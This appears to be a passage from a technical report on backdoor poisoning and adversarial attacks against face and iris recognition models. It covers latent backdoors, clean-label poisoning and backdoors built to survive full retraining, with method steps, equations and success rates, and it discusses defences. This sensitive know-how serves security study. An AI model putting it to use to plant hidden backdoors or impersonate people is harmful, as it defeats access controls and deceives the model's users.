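Li and colleagues first simulated the attack by drawing stripes on existing photographs, and gave each attacker three attempts. When they retrained a VGGFace classifier with 20 striped pictures of the victim, coloured stripes succeeded 88.6% of the time on 105 people from PubFig and 86.0% on 1,283 people from the YouTube dataset. Stripes without colour succeeded 76.6% and 72.9% of the time. They also tested systems that compare two faces without retraining. Coloured stripes succeeded 81.7% of the time on SphereFace, a public model, and 85%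 to 88% on commercial services from Baidu and Clarify.

The trial with a real lamp was much smaller and less successful. Five participants formed ten pairs of victim and attacker. Two phone models served as cameras, with the lamp about half a metre from the phone. With up to three attempts, the attack worked for between 10% and 40% of the pairs, depending on the phone, the recognition system and the type of stripe. Without the lamp, no participant passed as another. In one configuration, the success rate was 20% at one metre and zero at 1.5 metres. Li and colleagues suggest that sensor noise, automatic exposure and slightly misplaced colours explain the gap between simulation and reality. They propose using a stronger lamp or several lamps for longer distances, but did not test either.

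Li and colleagues retrained the classifier on striped pictures only in the simulation. In the physical trial, they left the recognition model unchanged and used the lamp only for the enrolment picture and the later attempt. They call both versions backdoor attacks, but the physical one exploits a weakness the model already had, because it can match pictures of two different people when both pictures have strong stripes.

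### Poisoning with correct labels

An inspector who compared faces with names would catch the attack by Wenger and colleagues, because the poisoned photographs are labelled with the wrong names. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that avoids this mismatch. The attacker alters only genuine photographs of the target, changing the pixels slightly. The labels stay correct, and the trigger doesn't appear in any of the photographs. A model trained on them later mistakes one particular person in sunglasses for the target. In the paper's example, an employee puts on a special pair to pass as the chief executive.

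To find the right changes, the attacker trains his own copy of the model and photographs the employee in the sunglasses. He computes how the model's weights would have to change for it to call those photographs the chief executive. This gives a list of numbers, the gradient g_a, with one entry per weight. He then computes the gradient g_p that the altered photographs of the chief executive would produce in ordinary training, and adjusts their pixels to reduce

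1 − (g_p · g_a) / (‖g_p‖ ‖g_a‖)

The fraction measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. For a model with two weights, suppose g_a is (3, 4) and the unaltered photographs give a g_p of (4, −3). The fraction is (12 − 12)/(5 × 5) = 0, so the result is 1, and training on these photographs does not help the attacker. If he can alter the pixels until g_p becomes (4, 3), the fraction is 24/25 and the result falls to 0.04. Training on correctly labeled pictures of the chief executive then changes the weights in almost the same way as training on mislabeled pictures of the employee would.

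Dao and colleagues tested this on 21,238 photographs of ten volunteers, nine men and one woman, taken over two months with seven objects. Their main model was a ResNet50 pretrained on VGGFace2, another large face collection. They altered 10% of the target's photographs, or 23 pictures for one volunteer. When each pixel value could change by up to 16 on a scale of 255, the attack with sunglasses succeeded on 97.8% to 100% of test photographs across five pairs of wearer and target. With a limit of 8, the success rate for the same pairs ranged from 0% to 98%.

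The larger changes leave visible specks in the picture, so the attacker has to choose between a reliable backdoor and an inconspicuous one. Dao and colleagues reduced this problem by making the changes smoother and fitting them to the image. For one pair at the limit of 8, this raised the success rate from 51.9% to 97.8%.

The choice of object mattered as much as the pixel limit. These are the results for two pairs at the limit of 8, without the smoothing:

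| Object in the tests by Dao and colleagues | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Face mask | 93.7% | 58.5% |
| Fake beard | 71.1% | 97.8% |
| Hat | 62.8% | 19.7% |
| Sunglasses | 46.6% | 25.3% |
| Earrings | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Headband | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Sticker | 0.0% | 65.1% |

Earrings again worked poorly, this time with different volunteers and a different method. Among the other objects, the one that works best for one pair of volunteer and target often isn't the best for another, partly because models recognise different people by different parts of the face. For one volunteer, the untampered model relied on the area around the eyes, which sunglasses hide, and for another it relied on the right cheek. With the same target, the attack worked 99.0% of the time for the first volunteer and 86.8% for the second.

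The backdoor is meant to work only for the chosen wearer, but other people passed as the target 12.5% of the time in the fake beard and 13.9% of the time in the sunglasses. Adding a term to the attacker's calculation that penalises these cases reduced the rates to 3.9% and 2.5%. The term had little effect on lookalike objects, and about half of the photographs of the chosen wearer in other objects resembling the beard still activated the backdoor.

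This attack needs far fewer pictures than the one by Wenger and colleagues, and no false labels, but the attacker must know more. His copy of the model has the same design as the company's and trains on the same dataset, so he must be able to see everyone's photographs even though he alters only a few.

### Triggers already in the photographs

Some datasets already contain objects that could serve as triggers. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two large public image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that often appear with many others. They represented each collection as a network, linking two kinds of object if they appear in the same pictures. An object with many links, such as jeans, is a candidate trigger. The team then chose kinds of object that often appear with jeans but seldom with one another, such as guitars, motorcycles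 and umbrellas, so that the model wouldn't confuse the trigger with something else.

With three such triggers from Open Images and a poison rate of 20%, the models reached an average attack success rate of 68%. Clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% without a backdoor. The attacker does not need to take photographs but must still change the labels. None of the experiments involved identifying people. The researchers excluded triggers such as eyes and hands because these could activate the backdoor by accident.

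Dao and colleagues found a case in which a face recognition backdoor needed no false labels. One of their volunteers wore black-framed glasses in most photographs. A ResNet50 trained on the unaltered data misidentified another volunteer as the glasses wearer in 26% of 121 test photographs. This second volunteer wore sunglasses in the test photographs but no accessories in the training ones. After the researchers added 12 correctly labeled photographs of the glasses wearer in the same sunglasses to the training data, the rate rose to 75%. With VGG16, it rose from 16% to 55%.

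The attack's success seems to depend heavily on the two people involved. Dao and colleagues compared five pairs and found that adding correctly labeled photographs of the target in sunglasses to the training set worked up to 81.5% of the time for one pair and never for the other four. Cleaning the data can remove most of the effect. With 23 sunglasses photographs in the training set, the attack succeeded 61.5% of the time. The rate fell to 6% after the researchers deleted the 34 pictures of the target whose internal features most resembled those of the other volunteer in sunglasses. At least 11 of those 34 were ordinary photographs of the target.

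## A backdoor planted in a celebrity model and inherited by an employee model

Most of the attackers in the trials with real objects had to get photographs into the company's own training data. An outsider who can't do that might tamper with a public face model and hope the company downloads it. But that model recognises only celebrities, so it has no label for the company's finance director. If the outsider attaches his trigger to a celebrity's label instead, the company removes that label when it replaces the model's final layer with one for its own staff. Yao and colleagues designed the latent backdoor to get around both problems.

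The attacker chooses a target he expects a later system to recognise, such as a company's finance director. He changes the weights of a celebrity model so that any face with the trigger produces nearly the same internal features as the target's face, then publishes the model. This model has no output for the director, so nobody can be misidentified as her yet. Later, the company downloads the model, adds her to the list of people it recognises and trains the last layers on genuine photographs of her. This standard procedure activates the backdoor by connecting the features of her face to her name. Anyone who shows the trigger now passes as the director, because it produces nearly the same features.

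One tampered teacher model can pass the backdoor to every student model trained to recognize the target. Yao and colleagues gave a light-hearted example in the slides for their conference talk, *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. A doctoral student learns that her department plans to introduce face recognition, so she tampers with a teacher model from Google, planting a backdoor that targets her supervisor. Five years later, she uses the backdoor to pass as him and approve her own thesis.

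The attacker needs photographs of the target, enough computing power to retrain a large model, and a way to distribute the tampered version. He doesn't need the company's photographs or access to its training. *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (Yao, 2020), the lead author's doctoral thesis, suggests finding targets and their pictures on LinkedIn or in public staff directories. It also points out that a model may sit on a provider's servers for years before a given customer downloads it, and an intruder could replace it at any time before then.

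### The five steps

The attacker collects photographs of the target and of other people. He gives the celebrity model a new final layer with outputs for all of them, then retrains the model so that its internal features distinguish the target from the others. If the later system will do a different task, such as iris recognition, he uses images suited to that task instead.

**Compute the trigger.** He fixes the trigger's position and shape with the mask m and searches for the colours Δ that solve

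Δ_opt = argmin_Δ Σ_x Σ_x_t D( F^K_t(A(x, m, Δ)), F^K_t(x_t) )

Here A(x, m, Δ) is a photograph x with the trigger pasted in, and x_t is a genuine photograph of the target. F^K_t is the output of layer K_t, an internal layer that the attacker chooses. In VGG-Face, layer 14 of 16 outputs a list of 4,096 numbers. D is the mean squared difference between two such lists. The attacker searches for trigger colours that bring the features of every triggered photograph as close as possible to the target's. This search doesn't change the model, and some other attacks on transfer learning only copy features in this way.

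**Adjust the weights.** The attacker records a typical list of features for the target,

φ = argmin_φ Σ_x_t D( φ, F^K_t(x_t) )

With D as the mean squared difference, φ is simply the average of the features from her photographs. He then retrains the model's weights θ to reduce

J(θ; x, y) = ℓ(y, F_θ(x)) + λ · D( F_θ^K_t(A(x, m, Δ_opt)), φ )

The term ℓ is the ordinary training error on the untriggered photograph x with its correct label y, which keeps the model useful. The other term measures how far the features of the triggered photograph are from the target's. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

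Suppose layer K_t had only two outputs, and two photographs of the target gave (0.8, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.0). Their average φ is (0.9, 0.1). If a stranger's face with the trigger gives (0.5, 0.5), the difference D is (0.4² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.16. If retraining moves the features of that triggered face to (0.88, 0.12), D falls to (0.02² + 0.02²)/2 = 0.0004, and the later layers receive almost the same numbers for the stranger as for the target.

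The attacker puts back the original output layer with the celebrities' names, which removes the target from the list. That layer no longer quite fits the altered layers before it, but Yao writes in his thesis that the attacker can retrain it on the original data and that this restores the teacher's normal accuracy. Neither the thesis nor the paper by Yao and colleagues gives the figure, which would be useful because recognising celebrities is the one task a company can test as soon as it downloads the model.

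The attacker publishes the model with instructions to freeze at least the first K_t layers. Legitimate publishers give similar advice, so the instructions don't look suspicious.

### Why the backdoor survives the company's training

An ordinary backdoor connects the trigger to a name in the final layer, so it is lost when the company replaces that layer. A latent backdoor instead makes the features of a triggered face nearly match those of the target's own face by layer K_t. If the company freezes the first K_t layers, its training can't change how they compute these features. When the company trains the later layers on photographs of the target, they learn to assign her name to such features, including those of a triggered face.

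Yao and colleagues present this reasoning as a lemma. Under the lemma, the latent backdoor becomes active "with a high probability" if the company freezes at least the first K_t layers of the student and the student's list includes the target. They argue in the proof that similar outputs at layer K_t lead to similar final results, however the company trains the remaining layers. They conclude that the student will identify a triggered face as the target with the same probability as its clean accuracy.

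The argument is informal because it doesn't establish how similar the features must be. In the example with two outputs, a later layer could compute 100 × (first output − 0.89). That would give +1 for the target's average features and −1 for the triggered stranger, although their first outputs differ by only 0.02. The company has no reason to train such a layer on purpose, since it never sees a triggered photograph, but the argument doesn't rule it out. The argument also assumes that the attacker's photographs of the target produce the same features as the company's, which may be taken years later with another camera.

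The experiments show that the two probabilities can differ widely. When the attacker had only one image of the target in a handwritten-digit task, the student model's clean accuracy was 97.5%, but the attack succeeded only 46.6% of the time. One image was evidently not enough to capture the target's features in that small model. The lemma explains why the attack can work, but its success rate has to be measured experimentally.

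The attacker wants K_t to be as low as possible, so that the backdoor survives even if the company retrains more of the later layers. But the early layers of VGG-Face output far more numbers, about 25,000 in some cases, and the optimisation often failed to match them. For faces, 14 was the lowest layer at which the attack worked well. Yao and colleagues suggest that an attacker with more photographs and computing power might succeed at an earlier layer.

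### Results on 65 new faces

In the main face experiment, Yao and colleagues randomly chose one of the 65 people in the student model as the target. The attacker had 45 photographs of this person, none of which the student used for training, and about 3,000 photographs of 31 people from the VGG-Face collection. When the researchers pasted the trigger onto other photographs from that collection, the student identified all of them as the target. The attack succeeded at the same rate on test photographs of the people in the student model.

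With a single photograph of the target, the attack still succeeded 92.4% of the time on average over 20 runs. The attacker also needs few photographs of other people. Pictures of eight people gave 100% success, and pictures of two gave 83.6%. In another test, four photographs per person gave 100% and two gave 93.1%. Anyone whose photograph is on a public staff page could therefore be a target, at least when the company's pictures resemble the attacker's.

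The student of the tampered teacher misclassified 8.2% of clean photographs, compared with 2.6% for the student of a clean teacher. In their conference slides, Yao and colleagues wrote that the attack does not compromise accuracy, but they printed this drop in accuracy beneath that statement. The statement does fit their digit and traffic-sign tests, in which accuracy rose slightly.

The size of the loss depended partly on the attacker's choice of layer. These are the results for faces when Yao and colleagues varied that layer and the number of layers the student froze:

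| Attacker's layer K_t | Layers frozen | Attack success | Clean accuracy, tampered teacher | Clean accuracy, untampered teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% | 91.8% | 97.7% |
| 14 | 15 | 100% | 91.4% | 97.4% |
| 15 | 15 | 100% | 94.0% | 97.4% |

The middle row shows that the company can freeze more layers than the attacker planned for without disturbing the backdoor. Accuracy fell least, by 3.4 points, when the attacker used layer 15, but a backdoor there would be easier to remove. The loss may have occurred because the attacker retrained the teacher on only 31 people plus the target, whereas its publisher had used about 2,600. Features tuned to so few faces may be worse at distinguishing new ones. Yao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

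### Betting on a future president

Yao and colleagues also tried a case in which the attacker doesn't yet know who the target will be. He wants to pass as the next US president in a face recognition system that the White House will build after the election. Before the election, he publishes a celebrity model with latent backdoors for several likely winners, each with its own trigger. Once the staff add the new president's photographs, the matching backdoor becomes active.

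In this test, the attacker used ten low-resolution portraits of each of nine political leaders, found through Google. To imitate the White House, the researchers trained a student model on about 1,700 frames of 13 people, taken from high-resolution YouTube videos of members of Congress. Because the two sets of pictures came from different sources, this test is harder and more realistic than the one with 65 faces.

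With one target and ten photographs, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time, and the student's clean accuracy was 97.1%. With a single photograph, it succeeded 90.0% of the time on average. The success rate stayed close to 100% with up to three targets in the same teacher but fell to about 60% with nine, because the attacker had to fit more triggers into the same weights. The student's clean accuracy hardly changed.

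Even with a 60% success rate, covering all nine candidates could be the attacker's best choice. Suppose that one of the nine is sure to win and that each is equally likely to. If he targets one of them, his chance of success is 99.8% divided by nine, or about 11%. With three targets it is about 33%, and with nine it is about 60%. An attacker interested in a company would usually know whom to target, because he can look up who the finance director is. He wouldn't know if he wanted to pass as whoever holds the post in five years.

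### Retraining more layers

The lemma applies only if the company freezes the first K_t layers, so Yao and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. They planted a backdoor at layer 14 of VGG-Face and trained student models with between 0 and 15 layers frozen. Retraining any layer before the 14th reduced the attack success rate to 0%. The retraining used only clean photographs, and someone could do it without knowing that a backdoor existed.

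The slides by Yao and colleagues give a slightly different condition, under which the defence works whenever the retrained layers include the attacker's chosen layer. This version fits the lemma better, because retraining layer 14 itself would already change the features the backdoor depends on. Either way, a company that follows the publisher's advice and trains only the last two layers, 15 and 16, leaves the backdoor intact.

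This defence is difficult for the organisations most likely to need it. In VGG-Face, layer 14 has roughly 100 million weights, connecting about 25,000 inputs to 4,096 outputs. The last two layers of a student model that recognises 65 people have about 17 million in total. A company that also retrains layer 14 must fit about 120 million weights instead of 17 million, using the same 6,000 photographs. With so many weights, the model can overfit, meaning it learns peculiarities of the training pictures that don't help with new ones. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, clean accuracy declined as the student retrained more layers on the same data.

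The company also can't tell which layer the attacker chose, so the safest course is to retrain all 16. Yao and colleagues suggest that it could instead attack its own copy of the teacher with a latent backdoor, find the earliest layer at which the attack works, and retrain from there. The typical user of a downloaded model lacks the skill and computing power to do that, and a better-equipped attacker might still succeed at an earlier layer. Yao and colleagues also tested two existing backdoor defences and tried blurring the pictures, but none of these stopped the attack without unacceptable drawbacks.

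### What the attack assumes

The attack works only if the company uses the tampered teacher and adds the target to its list. Yao observes in his thesis that a backdoor aimed at Elon Musk works whether the company labels him "Musk" or "Tesla Founder", because it depends on his face. An attacker can easily guess that a senior employee with a public profile will be on the list. It is harder to predict which teacher the company will use, so an attacker who wants to enter one particular building must get the company to choose his model. The attack suits someone who can influence that choice, or who has replaced a popular model and will attack whichever companies use it.

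The attack also assumes that the company will follow the standard advice on freezing. This is an unusual weakness, because the company can defeat the attack by ignoring the attacker's instructions.

The least realistic assumption is about the trigger, which Yao and colleagues added by digital editing. They describe the politician test as a real-world attack, but this refers to the realistic source of the target's photographs. In his thesis, Yao calls treating triggers as digitally edited pixels an "unrealistic assumption" of this work and almost all earlier research, and he turns to physical objects as triggers in the next chapter.

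At a real door, the attacker would have to print the square and hold it so that it appeared at the right size within the system's crop of his face. In the traffic-sign test, plain white, yellow and blue squares succeeded less than 5.5% of the time, so an attacker can't replace the computed pattern with a plain sticker. Pasquini and Böhme's webcam trial shows that a printed trigger can work against a face model, but that model was backdoored directly and didn't inherit the backdoor from a teacher. None of the latent backdoor experiments tested whether a worn object could activate an inherited backdoor.

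The later versions of the work don't change the main results. The thesis and the slides repeat the figures for faces and politicians. Yao and colleagues presented the conference paper in London in November 2019. In its abstract, they call latent backdoors "incomplete backdoors" that the student's training completes, and they again report that only one of four defences was effective.

### BadBone and models that nobody retrains

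Since 2019, companies have been able to adapt a model in new ways that don't change its weights. In one method, visual prompt learning, the company trains a pattern of pixels, called a prompt, and adds it to every picture before the model processes it. The prompt is usually a border around the picture. The company also assigns some of the model's existing outputs to its own categories, so an output that meant a kind of fish might now mean "automobile". The pretrained model, or backbone, stays frozen, which saves computing time and lets one backbone serve many tasks.

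Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, planted a backdoor in such a backbone that activates only when the picture contains both the trigger and a prompt trained for the target task. Because the attacker hasn't seen the victim's prompt, he trains his own on similar pictures. He then adjusts the backbone so that the trigger works with that prompt and normal accuracy is preserved. He repeats these two stages, and doesn't interfere when the victim later trains a new prompt.

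The trigger was a white square of 10 by 10 pixels in the corner of a picture measuring 224 by 224. It covered about 0.2% of the picture, compared with 4% in the latent backdoor tests. For one common backbone, ResNet50, Yang and colleagues obtained these results. The columns for the clean backbone show what happened when they trained a prompt for an untampered model:

| Pictures in the tests by Yang and colleagues | Attack success, tampered backbone | Same trigger, clean backbone | Clean accuracy, tampered backbone | Clean accuracy, clean backbone |
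|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 98.66% | 12.44% | 91.04% | 51.58% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.19% | 22.96% | 93.16% | 57.91% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 96.92% | 10.68% | 95.48% | 75.68% |

The tampered backbone was much more accurate than the clean one on all three tasks. Yang and colleagues explain that it had learned the task from the attacker's ordinary, untriggered pictures. The latent backdoor for faces, by contrast, lowered accuracy. A company that tried both backbones and kept the more accurate one would choose the tampered model. The only warning sign would be a small drop in accuracy on the original ImageNet task, from 76.15% to about 72%.

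Testing the trigger on the backbone alone would not reveal the backdoor. When Yang and colleagues pasted the square onto ImageNet pictures without a prompt, the backbone gave the target output 0.10% of the time, the same rate as a clean model. The victim's prompt didn't have to match the attacker's closely. When the victim trained a small patch inside the picture instead of a border, the backdoor still worked 97.28% of the time.

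A company that uses prompt learning doesn't retrain any layers, so it can't use the defence that worked against latent backdoors. But the attacker must know more about the victim's task. In the main tests, the attacker's pictures came from the same collections as the victim's and covered the same ten categories. When they came from a different collection of everyday pictures with matching categories, the attack succeeded 97.64% of the time.

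The only faces in Yang and colleagues' experiments were photographs sorted by gender, which they used to prepare a backbone before training a prompt for the animal and vehicle pictures. The trigger still worked 79.26% of the time, but clean accuracy was 11.50%, close to the 10% expected from guessing and too low for any company to deploy the model. The test shows how far accuracy can fall after a poor guess about the task, but it doesn't measure recognition of individual people. To reproduce the conditions of the main tests for an employee recognition system, an attacker would need pictures of everyone on the company's list, whereas the latent backdoor needs only pictures of the target and some unrelated faces.

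In *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, Help Net Security described BadBone as a laboratory demonstration and reported no known use in deployed systems. It added that the attack works only if the victim uses prompt learning and follows the provider's recommended assignment of outputs to categories. A cautious customer could choose a different assignment, much as a customer given a model with a latent backdoor could retrain more layers.

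### Backdoors that survive full retraining

By 2026, researchers had also found ways to plant a backdoor that survives when the victim retrains every layer. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) worked with pretrained image encoders, which turn pictures into features for many later tasks. They first reran several older attacks for comparison, including the latent backdoor. Under full retraining, it succeeded 2.26% of the time on aerial photographs of 45 kinds of scene, about the rate of a random guess. This agrees with Yao and colleagues' finding that retraining the early layers removes the latent backdoor.

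Their own attack succeeded 87.05% of the time in the same test, and the retrained model's clean accuracy was about 93%. To prepare for retraining, the attacker adapts several copies of the encoder to his own pictures and computes one trigger that works on all of them. He then trains the encoder on the ordinary task and the backdoor together. Finally, he trains it to stop responding to the trigger, so that the released version seems clean. The trigger succeeded 0.01% of the time before the victim's training, and clean training restored the backdoor.

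Jin and colleagues think the backdoor survives because it uses features that the ordinary task also needs, so the victim's training preserves them. In support, they found that encoders with higher accuracy on the ordinary task before the hiding stage tended to have a higher attack success rate after retraining, with a correlation of 0.54. Learning the task was not enough on its own, since an older attack reached 68% accuracy on it but succeeded only 12.30% of the time after retraining. The computed trigger was also necessary. When the researchers replaced it with random noise or the kind of trigger used for latent backdoors, retraining largely erased the effect.

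They also tested cases in which the attacker used one set of aerial photographs and the victim retrained on another, with "parking lot" as the target in both. An attack succeeded on a picture of something else if the model labeled it a parking lot with the trigger but not without it. The new attack succeeded on 87.46% of these pictures with a ResNet50 encoder. With two newer, widely used encoders, it succeeded on 48.91% (CLIP) and 39.74% (DINOv2). The latent backdoor stayed below 1% with all three.

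One of their medical tests shows why the strict definition matters. The task was to decide whether a tissue image contained a tumour, and the attacker wanted the answer "no tumor". With a ResNet50 encoder, the latent backdoor's success rate was 57.02% by the usual definition and 1.89% by the strict one. The higher figure includes images that had no tumour, which a clean model should also label "no tumor".

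The attack can fail if the victim's pictures differ too much from the attacker's. An attack prepared on photographs of house numbers succeeded 45.22% of the time when the victim retrained on similar photographs, but only 0.04% of the time when the victim retrained on handwritten digits with the same ten labels. These experiments did not involve faces, so it is unclear whether portraits from a staff page would be similar enough to a company's own photographs for the attack to survive full retraining. The attack did work with pictures from two sources in the politician test, but the student model's early layers were frozen.

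The trigger is also hard to use at a door because it is a faint pattern across the whole picture, like the random noise that Chen and colleagues tested. In this respect it is less practical than the square that Yao and colleagues used.

A company that tried to remove such a backdoor could wrongly believe it had succeeded. When Jin and colleagues removed little-used neurons from an infected model, the attack success rate fell from 87% to 20%, but clean accuracy also fell, from about 93% to 62%. After they trained the model on more clean pictures, clean accuracy recovered to 92%, but the attack success rate rose to 48%. A defence designed specifically for CLIP did better, flagging all five infected CLIP models and cutting the attack success rate to 2.15% while keeping clean accuracy at 95.07%.

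## Iris identification

A latent backdoor can also carry over from a face recognition model to an iris recognition model. Yao and colleagues tested this with a scenario in which a company plans to control access to its building by iris recognition. The attacker tampers with VGG-Face, a model trained on celebrity faces, and the company adapts it to photographs of its employees' eyes.

### Why a face model can serve irises

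A network trained on faces learns to respond to edges and fine texture, which irises also have. Boyd, Czajka and Bowyer (2020), in *Deep Learning-Based Feature Extraction in Iris Recognition*, tested how well such features identify irises. They gave iris images of 1,000 people to a ResNet50 trained only on faces, then trained a simple classifier on the output of each of its 53 convolutional layers. Each classifier had to pick the right iris out of 2,000, because left and right eyes counted separately. The classifiers for several layers were correct more than 97.5% of the time.

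Four of the last six layers did far worse, at 26% to 54%. Boyd and colleagues attribute this partly to their method, which compressed the output of those layers to fewer than 100 numbers per image. Even without this compression, a drop near the end is plausible because the last layers of a face model specialise in telling faces apart.

The survey *Ocular Recognition Databases and Competitions* (2019) describes face models that researchers later trained on irises or the area around the eye.

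The weakness of the last layers is a problem for the attacker, who plants the backdoor there. Suppose a late layer had two outputs and gave (0.52, 0.48) for the target's iris and (0.50, 0.50) for everyone else's. The mean squared difference between them is 0.0004, so any stranger's iris would already nearly match the target's. A trigger that reproduced the target's features would therefore make a picture look like an iris, but not specifically like the target's.

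The attacker therefore first retrains the face model on iris images, a few from the target and many from other people, so that the late layers learn to separate the target's irises from the rest. The remaining steps are the same as for faces. Yao and colleagues say this retraining is particularly important when the two tasks differ this much, but they don't report testing the attack without it.

### Results on 520 people and on eight

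In the larger experiment, Yao and colleagues divided CASIA IRIS, a research collection of about 16,000 images of 1,000 people, between the attacker and the company. The attacker had the images of 480 people and three images of the target. The company had the images of the other 520 people, including the target, and trained only the last of the model's 16 layers because it had so few images per person.

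In the smaller experiment, eight students from the laboratory photographed their own irises with their phones, which gave the company 160 training images. The attacker again used CASIA images of other people. For the target, he cropped five iris images from portraits he found through Google.

| Iris test by Yao and colleagues | Images of the target | Attack success | Clean accuracy, tampered teacher | Clean accuracy, untampered teacher |
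|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 people, CASIA | 3 | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| 520 people, CASIA | 1 | 78.6% | 91.1% | 90.4% |
| 8 volunteers | 5 | 90.8% | 96.2% | not reported |
| 8 volunteers | 1 | 77.1% | 97.7% | not reported |

The CASIA result is strong, since a random guess among the 520 people on the list would name the target about 0.2% of the time. The attack worked equally well on the company's own test images, which show people the attacker had no pictures of. The attacker had images of 480 other people, but irises from 32 of them were enough for a 100% success rate.

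The tampered teacher model did not reduce accuracy in the iris experiment, although it reduced accuracy by more than five percentage points in the main face experiment. The iris comparison favours the attacker, because the tampered model had already been trained on irises and the untampered one only on faces. This extra training may have hidden some damage from the backdoor. A fairer test would have first retrained the untampered model on the same iris images.

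The volunteer test uses a more realistic source for the attacker's pictures, but it is weak evidence about irises. A random guess among eight people is right 12.5% of the time, and a model can tell eight people apart without using iris texture. Eye colour or eyelid shape might be enough. Each volunteer used their own phone, so camera differences could also have raised clean accuracy, though they can't explain why features from the Google portraits matched the target.

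The portraits probably showed little iris texture. *Outsmarting Biometric Imposters* (Ogino, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2024) cites an international standard that specifies about 10 pixels per millimetre. A face 15 centimetres wide would have to be about 1,500 pixels wide in the image to meet it, and many portraits on the web are smaller. Yao and colleagues don't give the size of their crops.

### Differences from deployed iris systems

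Both experiments used closed-set classifiers. Boyd and colleagues wrote in 2020 that iris codes dominated commercial systems, and an attacker can't plant a backdoor in the fixed filters that produce these codes. However, the 2022 survey *Deep Learning for Iris Recognition* reports growing use of learned models at every stage, including image preparation. A system that compares iris codes could therefore contain a learned part, such as a model that locates the iris. These experiments don't show what a backdoor in that part could do.

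Near-infrared cameras would also interfere with the trigger, since Yao and colleagues computed its colours and an iris camera usually records only brightness. Iris software normally cuts out the ring around the pupil, unrolls it into a rectangle and discards the rest of the picture, so a square in the bottom right corner of an eye photograph would be lost. The attacker would need a trigger on the iris itself, perhaps on a patterned contact lens, but Yao and colleagues tested only digital squares.

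A company has more reason to retrain early layers for irises than for faces. With an untampered teacher, training the last two layers rather than just the last one raised accuracy on CASIA from 90.4% to 94.4%. Boyd and colleagues obtained their best results by retraining a whole network on more than 360,000 iris images. In the face experiment, retraining layers before the attacker's removed the backdoor completely, but Yao and colleagues didn't try this defence on irises.

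Few companies have 360,000 iris images. The rest could download the retrained network that Boyd and colleagues published, but they would again be relying on another organisation's training.

### Adversarial examples against iris codes

Fixed filters may still have weaknesses an attacker can exploit without tampering. To compute an adversarial example, the attacker needs to know how a small change to each pixel affects the result. An iris code hides this because its last step turns every filter output into a 0 or a 1, and most small changes don't change the bit.

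*Adversarial Examples to Fool Iris Recognition Systems* (Soleymani, Dabouei et al., 2019) solved this problem by training a neural network to imitate OSIRIS, an open-source iris program. OSIRIS turns an unrolled iris image of 64 by 512 pixels into a code of 196,608 bits. After training on 10,000 irises, the network reproduced this code with an error rate below 2%. Its output changes smoothly with the pixels.

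The attacker starts with an image of his own iris. At each step, the program makes every pixel slightly lighter or darker, whichever brings the image's code closer to the target's. It stops when the Hamming distance between the codes falls to 0.25. The system accepts a match at 0.32, a threshold that Soleymani and colleagues associate with a false match rate of one in a million.

They ran the attack on 3,040 images of 231 people with many step sizes and limits on the number of steps. Multiplying the two gives the largest possible change to any pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Grouped this way, their results are:

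| Largest change to a pixel | Passing as a chosen person | Avoiding recognition as oneself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2–4% | 2–5% |
| 0.05 | 36–50% | 50–58% |
| 0.10 | 83–95% | 91–98% |
| 0.20 | 93–100% | 96–100% |

A change of 0.05 is about 13 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. When the attacker has to imitate a particular person, success drops modestly in most of Soleymani and colleagues' figures, though they describe the drop as drastic.

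These rates assume that the system compares the whole code and that the attacker knows this. Soleymani and colleagues also considered a system that compares only 1,024 bits at randomly chosen positions. At a step size of 0.001, imitating a person on the whole code took about 50 steps on average. An attacker who knew the 1,024 positions needed 77 steps but changed the picture about 20% less than for the whole code. One who didn't know them needed 80 steps and changed it about 65% more than for the whole code. These averages cover only successful attacks, and Soleymani and colleagues give no success rates for the 1,024-bit system. Both attackers knew the filters well enough to train an imitation of them.

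The success rates also depend on the imitation, because Soleymani and colleagues used the network's code for the altered iris, not the one OSIRIS would produce. Ogino and colleagues trained a similar imitation, but they put the altered irises back into ordinary eye pictures and ran OSIRIS itself on 200 pairs of people. With changes of up to 24 levels out of 255, 93.5% of the pictures passed as the target, though at a much looser threshold, with a false match rate of one in 1,000. The same pictures fooled another iris-code program 58.5% of the time, but a neural network for iris recognition only 4% of the time.

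Ogino and colleagues then captured the pictures with two near-infrared cameras. The small changes can survive printing, since pictures printed on office paper deceived OSIRIS 93.5% of the time with one camera and 76.5% with the other. On an e-paper screen, which has a lower resolution, the rates were 9.5% and 42.5%.

Ogino and colleagues tested altered irises, made with their own improved method, against a liveness detector, the iris equivalent of the antispoofer. The detector rejected all of them. When the researchers also covered the pupil with a pattern computed to fool the detector, up to 58% of the pictures passed both the detector and OSIRIS. Training the detector on such patterns reduced the highest rate to 19.5%.

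### Printed irises

An attacker with a good image of the target's iris can print it without any of these calculations. Ruiz-Albacete, Tome-Gonzalez and colleagues (2008), in *Direct attacks using fake images in iris verification*, printed images of 54 eyes on high-resolution paper and held them in front of a commercial iris camera. Open-source recognition software located the iris in only 38% of the 432 resulting pictures. Among those, 49% matched the real person's enrolled iris at a threshold that admitted 0.1% of ordinary impostors, and 73% matched at a threshold that admitted 5%. If pictures in which the software failed to find the iris count as failed attempts, the success rate at the stricter threshold is about 19%. The test included no liveness detector.

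The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, defeated the iris scanner of Samsung's Galaxy S8 phone in 2017 with a photograph and a contact lens, according to *An Incremental Gray-box Physical Adversarial Attack on Neural Network Training* (Al-qudah, Aloqaily et al., 2023).

The attacker still has to obtain a detailed image of the iris. In *EMIRIS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) reconstructed such images from the electromagnetic signals that near-infrared sensors give off while sending data. The reconstructions deceived recognition models 53.47% of the time in tests on more than 3,000 samples from 50 people. The latent backdoor needs much less detail, since a few crops from online portraits were enough in the volunteer test.

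### Later research on eye models

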